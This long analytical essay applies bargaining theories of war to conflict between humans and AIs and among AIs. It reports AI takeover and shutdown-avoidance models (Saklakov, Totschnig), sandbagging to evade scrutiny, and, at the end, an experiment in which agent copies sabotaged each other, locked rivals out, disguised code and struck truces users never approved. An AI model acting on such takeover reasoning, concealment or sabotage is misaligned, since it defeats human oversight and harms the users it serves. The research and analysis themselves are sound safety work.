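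Fearon measures the losses from fighting relative to the value of what is at stake. Losing ten processors would be ruinous in a fight over twenty but negligible in a fight over a million. The range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting is therefore narrowest when the stakes are enormous and the damage is small.

The result assumes that neither side enjoys fighting, which rules out spiteful agents, and that neither prefers an even chance of getting everything to a certain half. The sides must also be able to divide the prize finely enough to reach a settlement within the range. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes cause many wars, because rivals can take turns, draw lots or pay compensation. Mafia families, for example, have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

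Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that rivals can reach a deal even when the prize can't be divided. A coin toss gives each side the same even chance as the war in the example, without the losses from fighting. But the deal may not hold, because the loser of the toss has nothing and could still start a war worth 0.4 to it.

### When the sides disagree about the odds

Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.7, while B puts A's chance at 0.4 and its own at 0.6. If fighting would cause each side losses worth 0.1 of the prize, A wants at least 0.6 of the prize and B wants at least 0.5. These demands add up to 1.1, so no division satisfies both. This happens because their estimates of A's chance differ by 0.3, which is more than their combined losses of 0.2.

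Fearon argues that two fully rational sides with the same information would reach the same estimate of how a war would go. If they disagree, each must know something the other doesn't, and something must be stopping them from sharing it. Each has a reason to mislead the other, by exaggerating its strength to get better terms or hiding it to keep the advantage of surprise.

Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at about even, provided Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence, and it knew how far its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan couldn't reveal its plan without making it less likely to work.

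Two sides can also go to war when they agree about the odds. Suppose both know the odds are even. War would do A damage equal to 0.1 of the prize's value. The damage to B is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, and only B knows which. To avoid war, B will give up as much as 0.6 of the prize in the first case and 0.9 in the second. A makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand. If A demands 0.6, it is sure to get it. If it demands 0.9, it gets 0.9 half the time and a war worth 0.4 the other half, for an average of 0.65. A does better on average by demanding 0.9 and accepting an even chance of war. Asking B how much damage it would suffer would not help, since B would give the lower figure in either case.

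A mediator could prevent this war by proposing an even split, which both sides prefer to fighting, whatever B's cost is. According to *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), such a compromise always exists if the sides know each other's strength, but no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace if strength itself is private information. A strong side will settle only for a large share. If claiming to be strong were enough to get a large share, every weak side would do the same, so a tough demand has to carry some risk of war.

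Smarter negotiators would face the same difficulty. Hammond and colleagues point out that these failures come from strategic incentives rather than a lack of ability, so general progress in AI may not remove them.

### When power is shifting

War can break out even if neither side has secrets. Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1 today and another 1 tomorrow, and whoever wins a war keeps the prize from then on. B would win a war today with probability 0.7, but a war tomorrow with probability only 0.2. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting.

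If B fights today, it expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If it waits, a war tomorrow will be worth only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to B, so A will need to offer barely more than that. Even if A hands over the entire prize today, B gets only about 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 by keeping the peace, which is less than 1.3, so B attacks today.

A and B are missing a deal that both would prefer to war. War today is worth 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A. If B got 0.7 of the prize on each day, it would have 1.4 in total and A would have 0.6. But this deal leaves A with 0.3 tomorrow, when it could get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by going to war and more than that by threatening to. B can work this out today, so it has no reason to rely on A's promise to keep the deal. This is a commitment problem, and it would disappear if something could bind A, such as a court with the power to enforce the deal or, for a machine, a verifiable limit on its future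 behaviour.

Whether B attacks depends on how far its chance of winning falls. In this example, B attacks only if that chance will be below 0.4 tomorrow. If that chance were falling from 0.7 to 0.5, A could hand over enough today to make up for what B would lose tomorrow.

A longer future makes a shift harder to compensate. Fearon considers a prize that yields 1 in every period for ever, with each period counting *γ* times as much as the one before. If A's chance of winning is *p*<sub>1</sub> now and *p*<sub>2</sub> from the next period on, B attacks when

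*γp*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *γ*)².

With *p*<sub>1</sub> = 0.3, *p*<sub>2</sub> = 0.8 and a cost of 0.1, B attacks even if it is impatient, with *γ* at only 0.5, because the left side is then 0.1 and the right side 0.025. B would lose part of the prize in every later period, but A can offer only the current period's prize before the shift happens.

In Fearon's account, a declining side like B fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, not because it expects its rival to attack tomorrow. The slower lineage in Harris's model is in a similar position, since it could foresee its 500 processors shrinking to about 8. But its decline is spread over 100 generations, which gives the faster lineage time to offer it something.

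Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but he is more cautious himself. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing strength, yet at the start of the crisis they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. Fearon thinks their fear made them more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

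Processors complicate bargaining because they are a source of power as well as a prize. A system that gives up processors to keep the peace makes its rival stronger, and the rival can then ask for more. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders. If power rises smoothly with resources, a series of small deals can still prevent war. The trap is most dangerous when even the smallest possible concession would greatly increase the rival's power.

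Powell describes another cause of war, in which deterring a threat costs more than eliminating it. If guarding against a rival costs 0.03 a year for the next 20 years, the total is 0.6, and a side may prefer a war that costs 0.1 and would probably end the threat.

*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

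### Whether humans and AIs would be especially prone to war

The philosopher Simon Goldstein thinks bargaining between humans and AIs would be unusually likely to fail. *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (Goldstein 2025) considers AIs that can reason strategically, have roughly human-level power, and have goals that conflict with ours. They could fight a civil war or a guerrilla campaign inside existing states, so they wouldn't need a government of their own. Goldstein treats them as one side, which is a large simplification if their goals have diverged from each other as well as from ours.

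He first argues that nobody would know who was likely to win. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely it is to win a war. Humans and AIs have never fought one, and they might fight over data and networks instead of territory. Biological weapons may not affect software. AIs also make decisions much faster than people do, through processes that people don't understand well, and they can behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training.

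All of this creates uncertainty, but two uncertain sides can still agree on the odds. If both put their chance of winning at 50%, the bargaining range is still 0.4 to 0.6. Goldstein anticipates this objection and gives three reasons why the estimates would differ: humans and AIs may analyse evidence differently, humans may be overconfident, and bluffing may work better than usual because the truth is so hard to check.

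Overconfidence seems the most serious of these. Humans who are certain of winning a war, but expect losses equal to 10% of the prize, will leave the AIs no more than 10% of it. AIs that expect the same losses will fight rather than accept this if they think their chance of winning is above 20%. The AIs could also encourage human overconfidence by concealing their strength, as Japan did. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne mention research in which leading models pretended to be less capable than they were to avoid closer scrutiny.

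The argument about different ways of analysing evidence is weaker, at least for language models, because they learn much of how to weigh evidence from human writing. Better information would not always prevent conflict, either. Powell observes that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. Humans who learned exactly how fast an AI was catching up with them might likewise decide to act sooner.

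### How fast AI power grows

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AIs to grow stronger quickly. Under scaling laws, models improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power. Some abilities emerge suddenly. AIs can also help develop better AIs, which speeds up progress. Sudden jumps are especially dangerous because they leave little time for one side to compensate the other.

This is in some tension with his doubts about measurement. The scaling laws he cites concern how accurately a model predicts text, and if test scores don't translate into a chance of victory, text prediction doesn't either. Still, it would be strange if systems that got much better at planning, programming and research became no more dangerous as opponents, so the direction of the shift is fairly clear even though nobody can quantify it.

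It is less clear that the declining side would go to war over it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt that states would attack a rival to stop its AI programme. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, they may be unable to destroy the programme, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless.

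Complacency is also a danger when humans face AIs directly, but the military obstacles mostly don't apply as long as people control the hardware, because they can stop training a model or switch it off. In Fearon's terms, they can start a "war" today and almost certainly win it with few losses. That makes preventive action more attractive, although a shutdown at this stage would hardly look like a war.

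Goldstein expects particular trouble over whether AIs may improve themselves and whether humans may keep an off-switch, because any concession on either would itself shift power. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, but this seems too strong. Humans could let an AI make one modest upgrade at a time, with tests in between. Small steps like these can keep the peace in Ethelred's trap. The approach would fail if one upgrade produced a sudden leap in ability.

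### Whether the two sides could limit a war

Goldstein also argues that humans and AIs would find it hard to keep a war limited. He describes a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war:

| | Other side limits its war | Other side wages total war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own payoff from limited war | 0.4 | 0 |
| Own payoff from total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Each side does best by matching the other, and both prefer it when both hold back. With these numbers, a side holds back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

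Human enemies often settle on limits to their fighting with the help of focal points, options that stand out so clearly that each side expects the other to choose them. People asked to pick the same positive number without talking to each other tend to pick 1. In war, coastlines and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons have worked in a similar way. Many of these limits depend on symmetry, since one side spares the other's cities to protect its own. AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory for a rival to spare, and their data centres may stand in the middle of human cities.

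The lack of focal points explains how a war might escalate better than why one would start. In Fearon's model, the prospect of total war should make both sides more willing to settle, because it raises the cost of fighting. If each side's cost rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the bargaining range in the example with even odds widens from 0.4–0.6 to 0.2–0.8. Missing focal points could therefore make wars rarer but more destructive, provided both sides see the danger in advance.

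The two sides might also find new focal points. Power stations and data centres are easy to recognise, and a language model has been trained on text about the human conventions even if it has no cities of its own. Fearon doubts that two parties who can talk to each other would often fail to solve a pure coordination problem. Goldstein's case is strongest where coordination is mixed with distrust, or where events move too fast for talks.

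### AIs far stronger than humans

Goldstein leaves out AIs that are dramatically stronger than humans, arguing that models of strategic conflict don't apply to people who step on anthills. The formula can still be applied to such a case. If the AIs would win 99% of the time and lose 0.001 of the value at stake by fighting, war is worth 0.989 to them, so humans could get at most 0.011 by bargaining. A bargaining range exists, but it leaves humans almost nothing. Cappelen and colleagues likewise note that deterrence needs some comparability in power and starts to break down when one side is superintelligent.

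The exclusion fits badly with the claim that AI power grows fast, because AIs that grow fast will not stay at human level for long. If humans expect AIs to become far stronger than they are, that expectation can also cause a war before such AIs exist. In the two-day example, if humans expect to have no chance of winning tomorrow, waiting gets them at most the whole prize today and nothing tomorrow. They do better to fight now if 2*p* − 0.1 > 1, where *p* is their present chance of winning, which means *p* must be above 0.55.

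If nobody acts in time, even a peaceful settlement could leave humans worse off. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that bargaining guarantees a party only what it would get if the talks failed, which can be less than it had before it met the other party. In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about humans leaves them as well off as before only while it depends on what they supply, or while they can cause it losses that are large compared with what it can produce. Mohseni assumes, rather than derives from the model, that both kinds of leverage shrink as AI becomes more capable.

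Mohseni also mentions Barnett's counterargument that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. Such an AI would have less reason to force humans to work, but if it were indifferent to them, it could still have reason to take the land and energy they use.

### Attacking out of fear

The conflicts discussed so far are over a prize. Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, argues that an artificial general intelligence might instead come to see humans as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. If each side could destroy the other, the result could be an all-out war. Totschnig says that Bostrom, Omohundro and others have neglected this danger by focusing on systems that carry out their objectives in unforeseen ways. Totschnig also warns that their search for ways to control AI could cause the catastrophe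 it is meant to prevent.

The charge of neglect is slightly overstated, since Omohundro's drive toward self-preservation already gives a system a reason to act against anyone who might switch it off. Totschnig's emphasis is different, though, because his AI is hostile to humans in order to survive and might leave them alone if it judged itself safe.

An earlier conference abstract, *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists the prisoner's dilemma among its keywords. In this game, each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer mutual peace to mutual attack. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that the players already have complete information, so better understanding or communication wouldn't help them.

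Whether mutual vulnerability creates a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much a side gains by striking first. Suppose two sides share a prize of 1 equally while they are at peace, have even odds if both strike at once, and lose 0.1 each in any war. Each side's payoffs are then:

| Chance that a lone first striker wins | Neither strikes | Only this side strikes | Only the other side strikes | Both strike |
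| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 59% | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.4 |

In the 80% case, striking is better whatever the other side does. It yields 0.7 rather than 0.5 if the other side holds off, and 0.4 rather than 0.1 if the other side strikes too, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeating the game doesn't help them, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate in the next round.

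In the 59% case, a side does best to hold back if it trusts the other, but it strikes if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the other will. Baliga and Sjöström call this the Hobbesian trap. A few players might attack regardless. Others strike first because they can't rule out that they are facing one of these players, and the fear spreads to those who only wanted security. They argue that Hobbes's war of every man against every man was such a trap and not a prisoner's dilemma, because most people in it would stay peaceful if they could be sure that others would too.

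Totschnig's scenario sounds more like the trap, because the war starts when the AI comes to see humans as a threat, and credible reassurance could prevent it. In a prisoner's dilemma, the AI would attack even if it were certain that humans meant it no harm. Fearon also doubts that first-strike advantages are often large enough to make attack the best choice whatever the other side does. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer. Striking first might bring a greater advantage in cyberattacks between AIs, but nobody has measured it.

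*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) helps test the warning about control. In its model, an AI earns a reward of 1 in each period, a reward one period later counts for 0.99 times as much, and humans have a 1% chance of shutting the AI down in each period. Obeying is then worth about 50 to the AI. Taking over is worth 99 before subtracting losses from the fight, because the AI earns nothing while it seizes control but is safe from shutdown afterwards. It therefore attacks if those losses are less than about 49. Saklakov concludes that peace is stable only if the AI would be worse off fighting than obeying, since humans would otherwise foresee the attack and shut it down first.

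If the chance of a shutdown were zero, obeying would be worth 100, and the AI would have no reason to attack even if fighting did no damage. To that extent the model supports Totschnig, because the threat of shutdown creates the motive for war. But in the model, a takeover always succeeds and brings the AI nothing except safety. If a failed attempt meant destruction, the AI would need about a 51% chance of success before an attack was worthwhile, even if the fighting itself did no damage, so controls that kept its chances below that would prevent an attack. If a takeover also doubled its reward, success would be worth 198, so a promise never to shut it down wouldn't be enough to keep it peaceful.

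The humans and the AI in this model also can't make each other offers, so the model doesn't explain why they would fail to reach a settlement, which is Fearon's question. Totschnig's warning applies best to controls that threaten an AI with shutdown but are too weak to stop it from fighting back.

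## Whether AI systems could make agreements that humans cannot

Fearon attributes many wars to secrets and unreliable promises. AI systems might have remedies that people lack, because one program can read another's code and two programs can jointly write a third. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) expects these remedies to work so well that "sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent". He imagines one system that designs tiny machines and secretly wants staples, and another that checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs. It could also hide the code of a new superintelligence in a design, written so that the checker can see that the new system will divide the universe between the designer and the checker.

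### Programs that read each other

In the prisoner's dilemma where a lone first striker wins 80% of the time, both sides strike and get 0.4 each, although peace would give them 0.5. (A lone striker gets 0.7 and leaves its rival with 0.1.)

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game in which each side submits a program to a shared computer instead of choosing an action. Each program can read the other's text before it acts. Suppose both sides submit the program "If the other program is identical to this one, hold back; otherwise, strike." The programs are identical, so both sides hold back.

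1. The two texts match, so both programs hold back and each side gets 0.5.
2. If B switches to a program that always strikes, the texts no longer match. A's program strikes too, and B gets 0.4.
3. If B switches to some other program that holds back, A's program still strikes, and B gets 0.1.

Neither A nor B can get more than 0.4 by switching, so both keep the original program. This is a program equilibrium, a set of programs in which no side can do better by replacing only its own. It produces peace even in a game played once, with no reputation to protect and no later round in which to retaliate.

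Two programs that always strike are also in equilibrium, so readable code makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. Tennenholtz proves that programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could get if the others tried to minimize its payoff. If war is worth 0.4 to each side, suitable programs could enforce a split of 0.55 to 0.45 in favour of either one. The sides can't work out which split to choose just by reading each other's code. If A submits a program for one split and B submits a program for the other, the programs' texts don't match and the two sides fight.

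Requiring identical text is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a single comment to one program would end the cooperation. A less fragile program searches for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will hold back, and strikes if it finds none. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes the surprising result that two copies of this program hold back if the length limit is high enough.

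Both copies can hold back, even though each does so only after proving that the other will, because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Roughly, if a proof system can show that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement. Let the statement be "both copies hold back". If the copies found a proof of it, they would both hold back, which would make it true. The proof therefore exists, and the copies can find it.

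Programs can also simulate each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates without simulating with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. If that probability is 5% and two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after 20 runs on average, and both cooperate. With three players, the simulations are harder to stop because each one starts nearly two more on average.

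Language models can already read simple programs of this kind. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right in 88% of cases, even after the researchers removed the comments and disguised the class names.

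But a short script is much easier to read than a neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* (2023) compares AIs reading each other's source code to humans coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans. An AI could use a short, readable program to negotiate for it, but its rival would still need some assurance that the AI would keep the agreement.

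Duclaux and colleagues also modelled programs that get only partial information about each other, as an AI might by questioning another without seeing its weights. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, the programs could sustain more cooperation when they knew more about each other.

### Whether the inspected code is the code that runs

Japan couldn't prove its strength to Russia in 1904 without revealing its war plan. Clifton suggests that AIs could avoid this problem by making copies of themselves that inspect each other and report back only what the two sides need for a bargain. In the 1904 case, this would be like copies of the two general staffs comparing plans in private and reporting only each side's odds of winning.

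The inspected system also has to be the one that acts. Tennenholtz can assume this because the shared computer runs the files it receives. Two AIs in rival data centres have no such computer, so one could show the other peaceful code and run something else. It could also run the inspected code while a hidden copy prepares an attack from rented servers, which inspecting a single machine cannot rule out.

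Verification doesn't have to be perfect, though. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose A thinks there is a probability *q* that B's code is a decoy and B will strike. Trusting the code is worth 0.5 × (1 − *q*) + 0.1 × *q* to A. Refusing to trust it is worth 0.4, because both sides then strike. A does better by trusting B if *q* is below 25%. If a lone first striker were certain to win, the limit would be about 17%.

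Clifton gives several reasons why AIs might lack good ways to verify each other when they first need them. Designing a more transparent successor takes time, and an AI that stops to do so may fall behind. AIs may also be able to start destructive conflicts before they can scrutinise each other. Even very advanced systems could be too complex to check if the only way to find out how willing one is to fight is to simulate it in many situations, using a lot of computation.

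### Merging goals

Two AIs could build a successor together, with each checking the work, instead of inspecting each other. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compares this to a merger between companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep managers acting in the owners' interests. Dai suggests that merging might be much more attractive for AIs.

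The usual recipe for merging two goals is to give the successor a weighted sum of them,

*U* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*U*<sub>2</sub>,

where *U*<sub>1</sub> and *U*<sub>2</sub> are the utilities of the two original AIs and the weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> add up to 1.

Suppose there are 50 units of matter and 50 of energy. One AI values each unit of matter at 1 and each unit of energy at 0.5, and the other does the reverse. If each takes half of everything, each gets 25 × 1 + 25 × 0.5 = 37.5. If the first takes all the matter and the second takes all the energy, each gets 50. A successor that gave equal weight to both AIs' values would choose the second division, because it puts each unit to the use that adds most to the weighted sum.

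The gain comes entirely from the difference in tastes. If both AIs valued matter at 1 and energy at 0.5, their total would be 75 however they divided the resources, whereas here it can reach 100. The difference also makes war less attractive. Winning everything is worth 75 to either AI, so an even chance of winning is worth only 37.5, even if fighting destroys nothing. An AI with an 80% chance of winning would expect 60 from such a war, and its rival would expect 15. But an agreement giving the stronger AI all the matter and 20 units of energy would also be worth 60 to it, and would be worth 30 to its rival.

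Diverging goals can make peace more valuable, as long as the AIs value resources in different proportions. If both mainly need matter and energy for processors, they will probably want similar amounts of each, and most of this added value disappears.

The AIs also have to agree on the weights. In this example, any weight between 1/3 and 2/3 on the first AI's goal leads to the same trade. If the weight is above 2/3, the successor gives the first AI everything.

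Fixed weights aren't always best, either. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a robot that divides a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Half the cake is worth 20 to either of them, and the whole cake 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. An even split gives each 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

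Critch and Russell prove that an agent serving parties with different beliefs has to shift its priorities in this way to get the most for them. The agent multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what the agent has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's.

Bob now has no cake and a good reason to break the agreement. A joint successor solves this commitment problem only if Bob can no longer rewrite it or take the cake by force. Critch and Russell acknowledge that owners usually keep some control over the agents that serve them, and they leave this case to future work. (Critch hopes that such methods will lead rival nations to share a powerful AI instead of racing to build one each.)

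Merging also requires each AI to have a utility function, and current language models may not have a stable one. Suppose an AI's value for energy rose from 0.5 to about 1.24, a typical shift between contexts in measurements by Trhlik and colleagues. The trade that gave it only matter would still be worth 50 to it, but an even split would now be worth about 56, so it would prefer the split to the deal it had made.

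Human control could be another obstacle. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that an AI that lets people shut it down or change how it works seemingly couldn't merge with one that doesn't. The first AI can't guarantee what it will be doing next year, because its developers might change their minds.

### Races to commit first

An AI that can bind itself to a peace treaty can also bind itself to a threat. Suppose two evenly matched sides want a prize worth 1, and war is worth 0.4 to each. If A irrevocably commits to fighting unless it gets 0.59, B does best to accept the remaining 0.41. B could do the same to A, so each has a reason to commit first. If both make this commitment before learning that the other has, their demands add up to 1.18, which is more than the prize is worth, and they fight.

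Assume that the sides split the prize evenly if neither commits:

| | Other side waits | Other side commits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own payoff from committing | 0.59 | 0.4 |
| Own payoff from waiting | 0.5 | 0.41 |

Committing is the better choice for a side unless it thinks the other is more than 90% likely to commit too. With a demand of 0.55, that threshold would fall to 50%. The sides have the most reason to race to commit when the demands are large, because giving in is then hardly better than fighting.

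Clifton argues that even perfect disclosure and perfectly credible promises wouldn't remove this danger, since AIs will sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. Better tools for making commitments credible could increase it, because an AI that can make its threats credible may make more of them.

Two AIs that find they have made incompatible demands may not be able to solve the problem by each dropping its demand. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* explains that if a rival knows an AI will back down, it can exploit this by demanding more, so the AI may decide to stick to its demand. DiGiovanni gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, and only then see what the other has done.

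*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) treats the time before bargaining as part of the contest. In its model, two agents, Alice and Bob, begin bargaining once each knows which program the other has committed to. Until then, each can commit to part or all of a program, think further, or develop better ways of making commitments. For example, Alice might commit only to never accepting less than half and decide the rest of her program later.

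Alice can also refuse to find out what Bob has committed to until she is able to commit to the program she really wants. An early demand helps Bob only if it influences Alice, so he has less reason to make one if she can't see it. But Bob might do the same, and then they could make incompatible demands without either having seen the other's.

The model includes no secrets and every commitment in it is fully credible, yet Alice can still lock in a demand for 50% while Bob locks in one for 70%. The model leaves out reputation and the choices of the AIs' developers, either of which could discourage hasty commitments. Faster verification should also help, by shortening the time in which both sides can commit before either sees the other's demand.

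### Making failure less destructive

Incompatible demands don't have to end in total war. A commenter on the bargaining post imagines two sides that each want 51% of a pie. Each side destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If both end up with *x*, then *x* = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − *x*), so each side keeps 47% and they destroy 6% of the pie between them.

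Safe Pareto improvements are a more general approach. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. It is safe if this holds no matter how the parties would have bargained without it. DiGiovanni describes one proposal, in which AIs bargain as they otherwise would but replace any war with a simulated one and honour the result.

A simulated war could help two sides that disagree about the odds. If the prize is worth 1, A puts its chance of winning at 70%, B puts its own at 60%, and a real war would reduce each side's payoff by only 0.1, then A expects 0.6 from fighting and B expects 0.5. These add up to more than 1, so no division of the prize satisfies both. A simulated war involves almost no losses, so A expects 0.7 from it and B expects 0.6, and both prefer it to a real war. They don't need to agree on who would win, but they need to trust the simulation. The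 loser also has to give up the prize while its real forces are intact, which again requires a binding commitment.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, a game in which two players each choose to dare or swerve, and the result is disastrous if both dare. In the example, the second player can also concede, which yields 8 for the first player and 0 for the second. The second player would never concede voluntarily, but a binding agreement can use this option to create more value to share. Under the agreement, the players choose "dare" or "swerve" only as labels, then carry out whatever the agreement specifies for that pair of labels.

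| Choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if only the first player picks "dare", the second concedes and the first gives it 3, which leaves the first with 5 and the second with 3. If both pick "dare", they draw lots, with a 5/12 chance that they crash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve.

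Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the agreement doesn't change when a player should dare. In both games, a player should dare if it thinks the chance of the other daring is less than one in six. Two players who each expect the other to swerve wouldn't agree to toss a coin for the better outcome, because each already expects to get it. But they can both accept this agreement, since it leaves neither worse off in any of the four cases.

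Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could train his AI agent to care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 as about stopping the advertisements. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refused and she burned the money, Bob would lose nothing.

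Oesterheld and colleagues tested surrogate goals on language models in 101 scenarios. Telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked much less well than fine-tuning or a three-step procedure. The procedure detects the substitute threat, translates it into the ordinary one and has the model respond to the translation, so nothing in the text it responds to shows that the threat is harmless. The procedure also had the fewest side effects on other behaviour. For surrogate goals to work against a real opponent, Alice has to believe that the agent cares about the burned money.

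*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) uses programs that renegotiate only when their original demands clash. DiGiovanni illustrates this with two AIs bargaining over the values of a successor. One demands 50%, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. With renegotiation, they make the same demands, but if these clash, both try to take over without doomsday devices instead, so their fight destroys less of the world.

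Safe Pareto improvements can also lead parties to take more risks. If an AI expects a clash to do little damage, it may start with a higher demand, so its rival may refuse to take part. DiGiovanni therefore looks for agreements in which each side can verify that the other would have demanded just as much without them. Parties may also disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to adopt, since some favour one side more than others do.

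DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use such agreements by default, but worries that early mistakes could prevent them. For example, developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal.

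## What AI agents did when given incompatible goals

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) described an experiment in which three copies of a single language model fought over a shared computer after receiving tasks that could not all succeed. The copies had none of the tools that theorists imagine for advanced AIs, such as readable code or binding commitments, and no dedicated channel for talking to each other.

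### Three copies and one program

Three copies of an AI model fought over a backend, the part of a web service that runs on a server. The backend was written in Python and ran on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). Each copy worked from a separate virtual machine. One was told to rewrite the backend in the programming language Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript, and at the start none knew that the others existed. Each episode lasted up to four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model.

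Agents given incompatible goals found that something kept undoing their work. Every tested model quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose, and began to sabotage them while protecting its own work. The agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs, and disguised their own code as something harmless or as a rival's.

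Some agents hesitated. A copy of Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, wrote that it could revoke the other agents' access. It called this "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", then considered whether an endless fight that left the service unusable would be worse.

### How the conflicts ended

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes:

- One agent won by force, usually by locking the others out.
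- All but one of the agents gave up and refused to take part any further.
- All the agents agreed to a truce.
- Nothing was settled when the time ran out.

Most episodes with the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually reached a settlement within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce.

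That figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out and only later restored their access, and Anthropic counted these as truces too. Still, an agent that cared only about getting the backend into Rust would have had no reason to let the others back in after it had won.

Many truces began with an apology. Agents removed their sabotage, left notes in the shared code explaining that they had conflicting instructions, and asked for a human to step in. A copy of Opus 4.8 wrote that it had behaved badly while its peers had "behaved with integrity".

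In several episodes, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to a contest instead. They tested a version in each language and kept the one that performed best. Like the lotteries Fearon mentions, a contest can settle who gets an indivisible prize, although here the odds were not even. The Rust agent that proposed one contest expected Rust to win. In its private reasoning, it called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to appear to be choosing measures that favoured Rust.

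The Go and TypeScript agents lost and gave up the codebase as they had agreed to, though nothing bound them to the result. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that two of the three users did not get the migration they had asked for, because of a deal that none of them had approved. A truce that hands the decision back to a human avoids this problem.

### Why copies of one model fought

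The three agents had the same weights, so they came into conflict without any drift in values across generations. The conflict arose because each was told to rewrite the same backend in a different language, and the backend couldn't be in all three at once. If each agent had received its own copy, their goals would have differed just as much without any conflict of interest.

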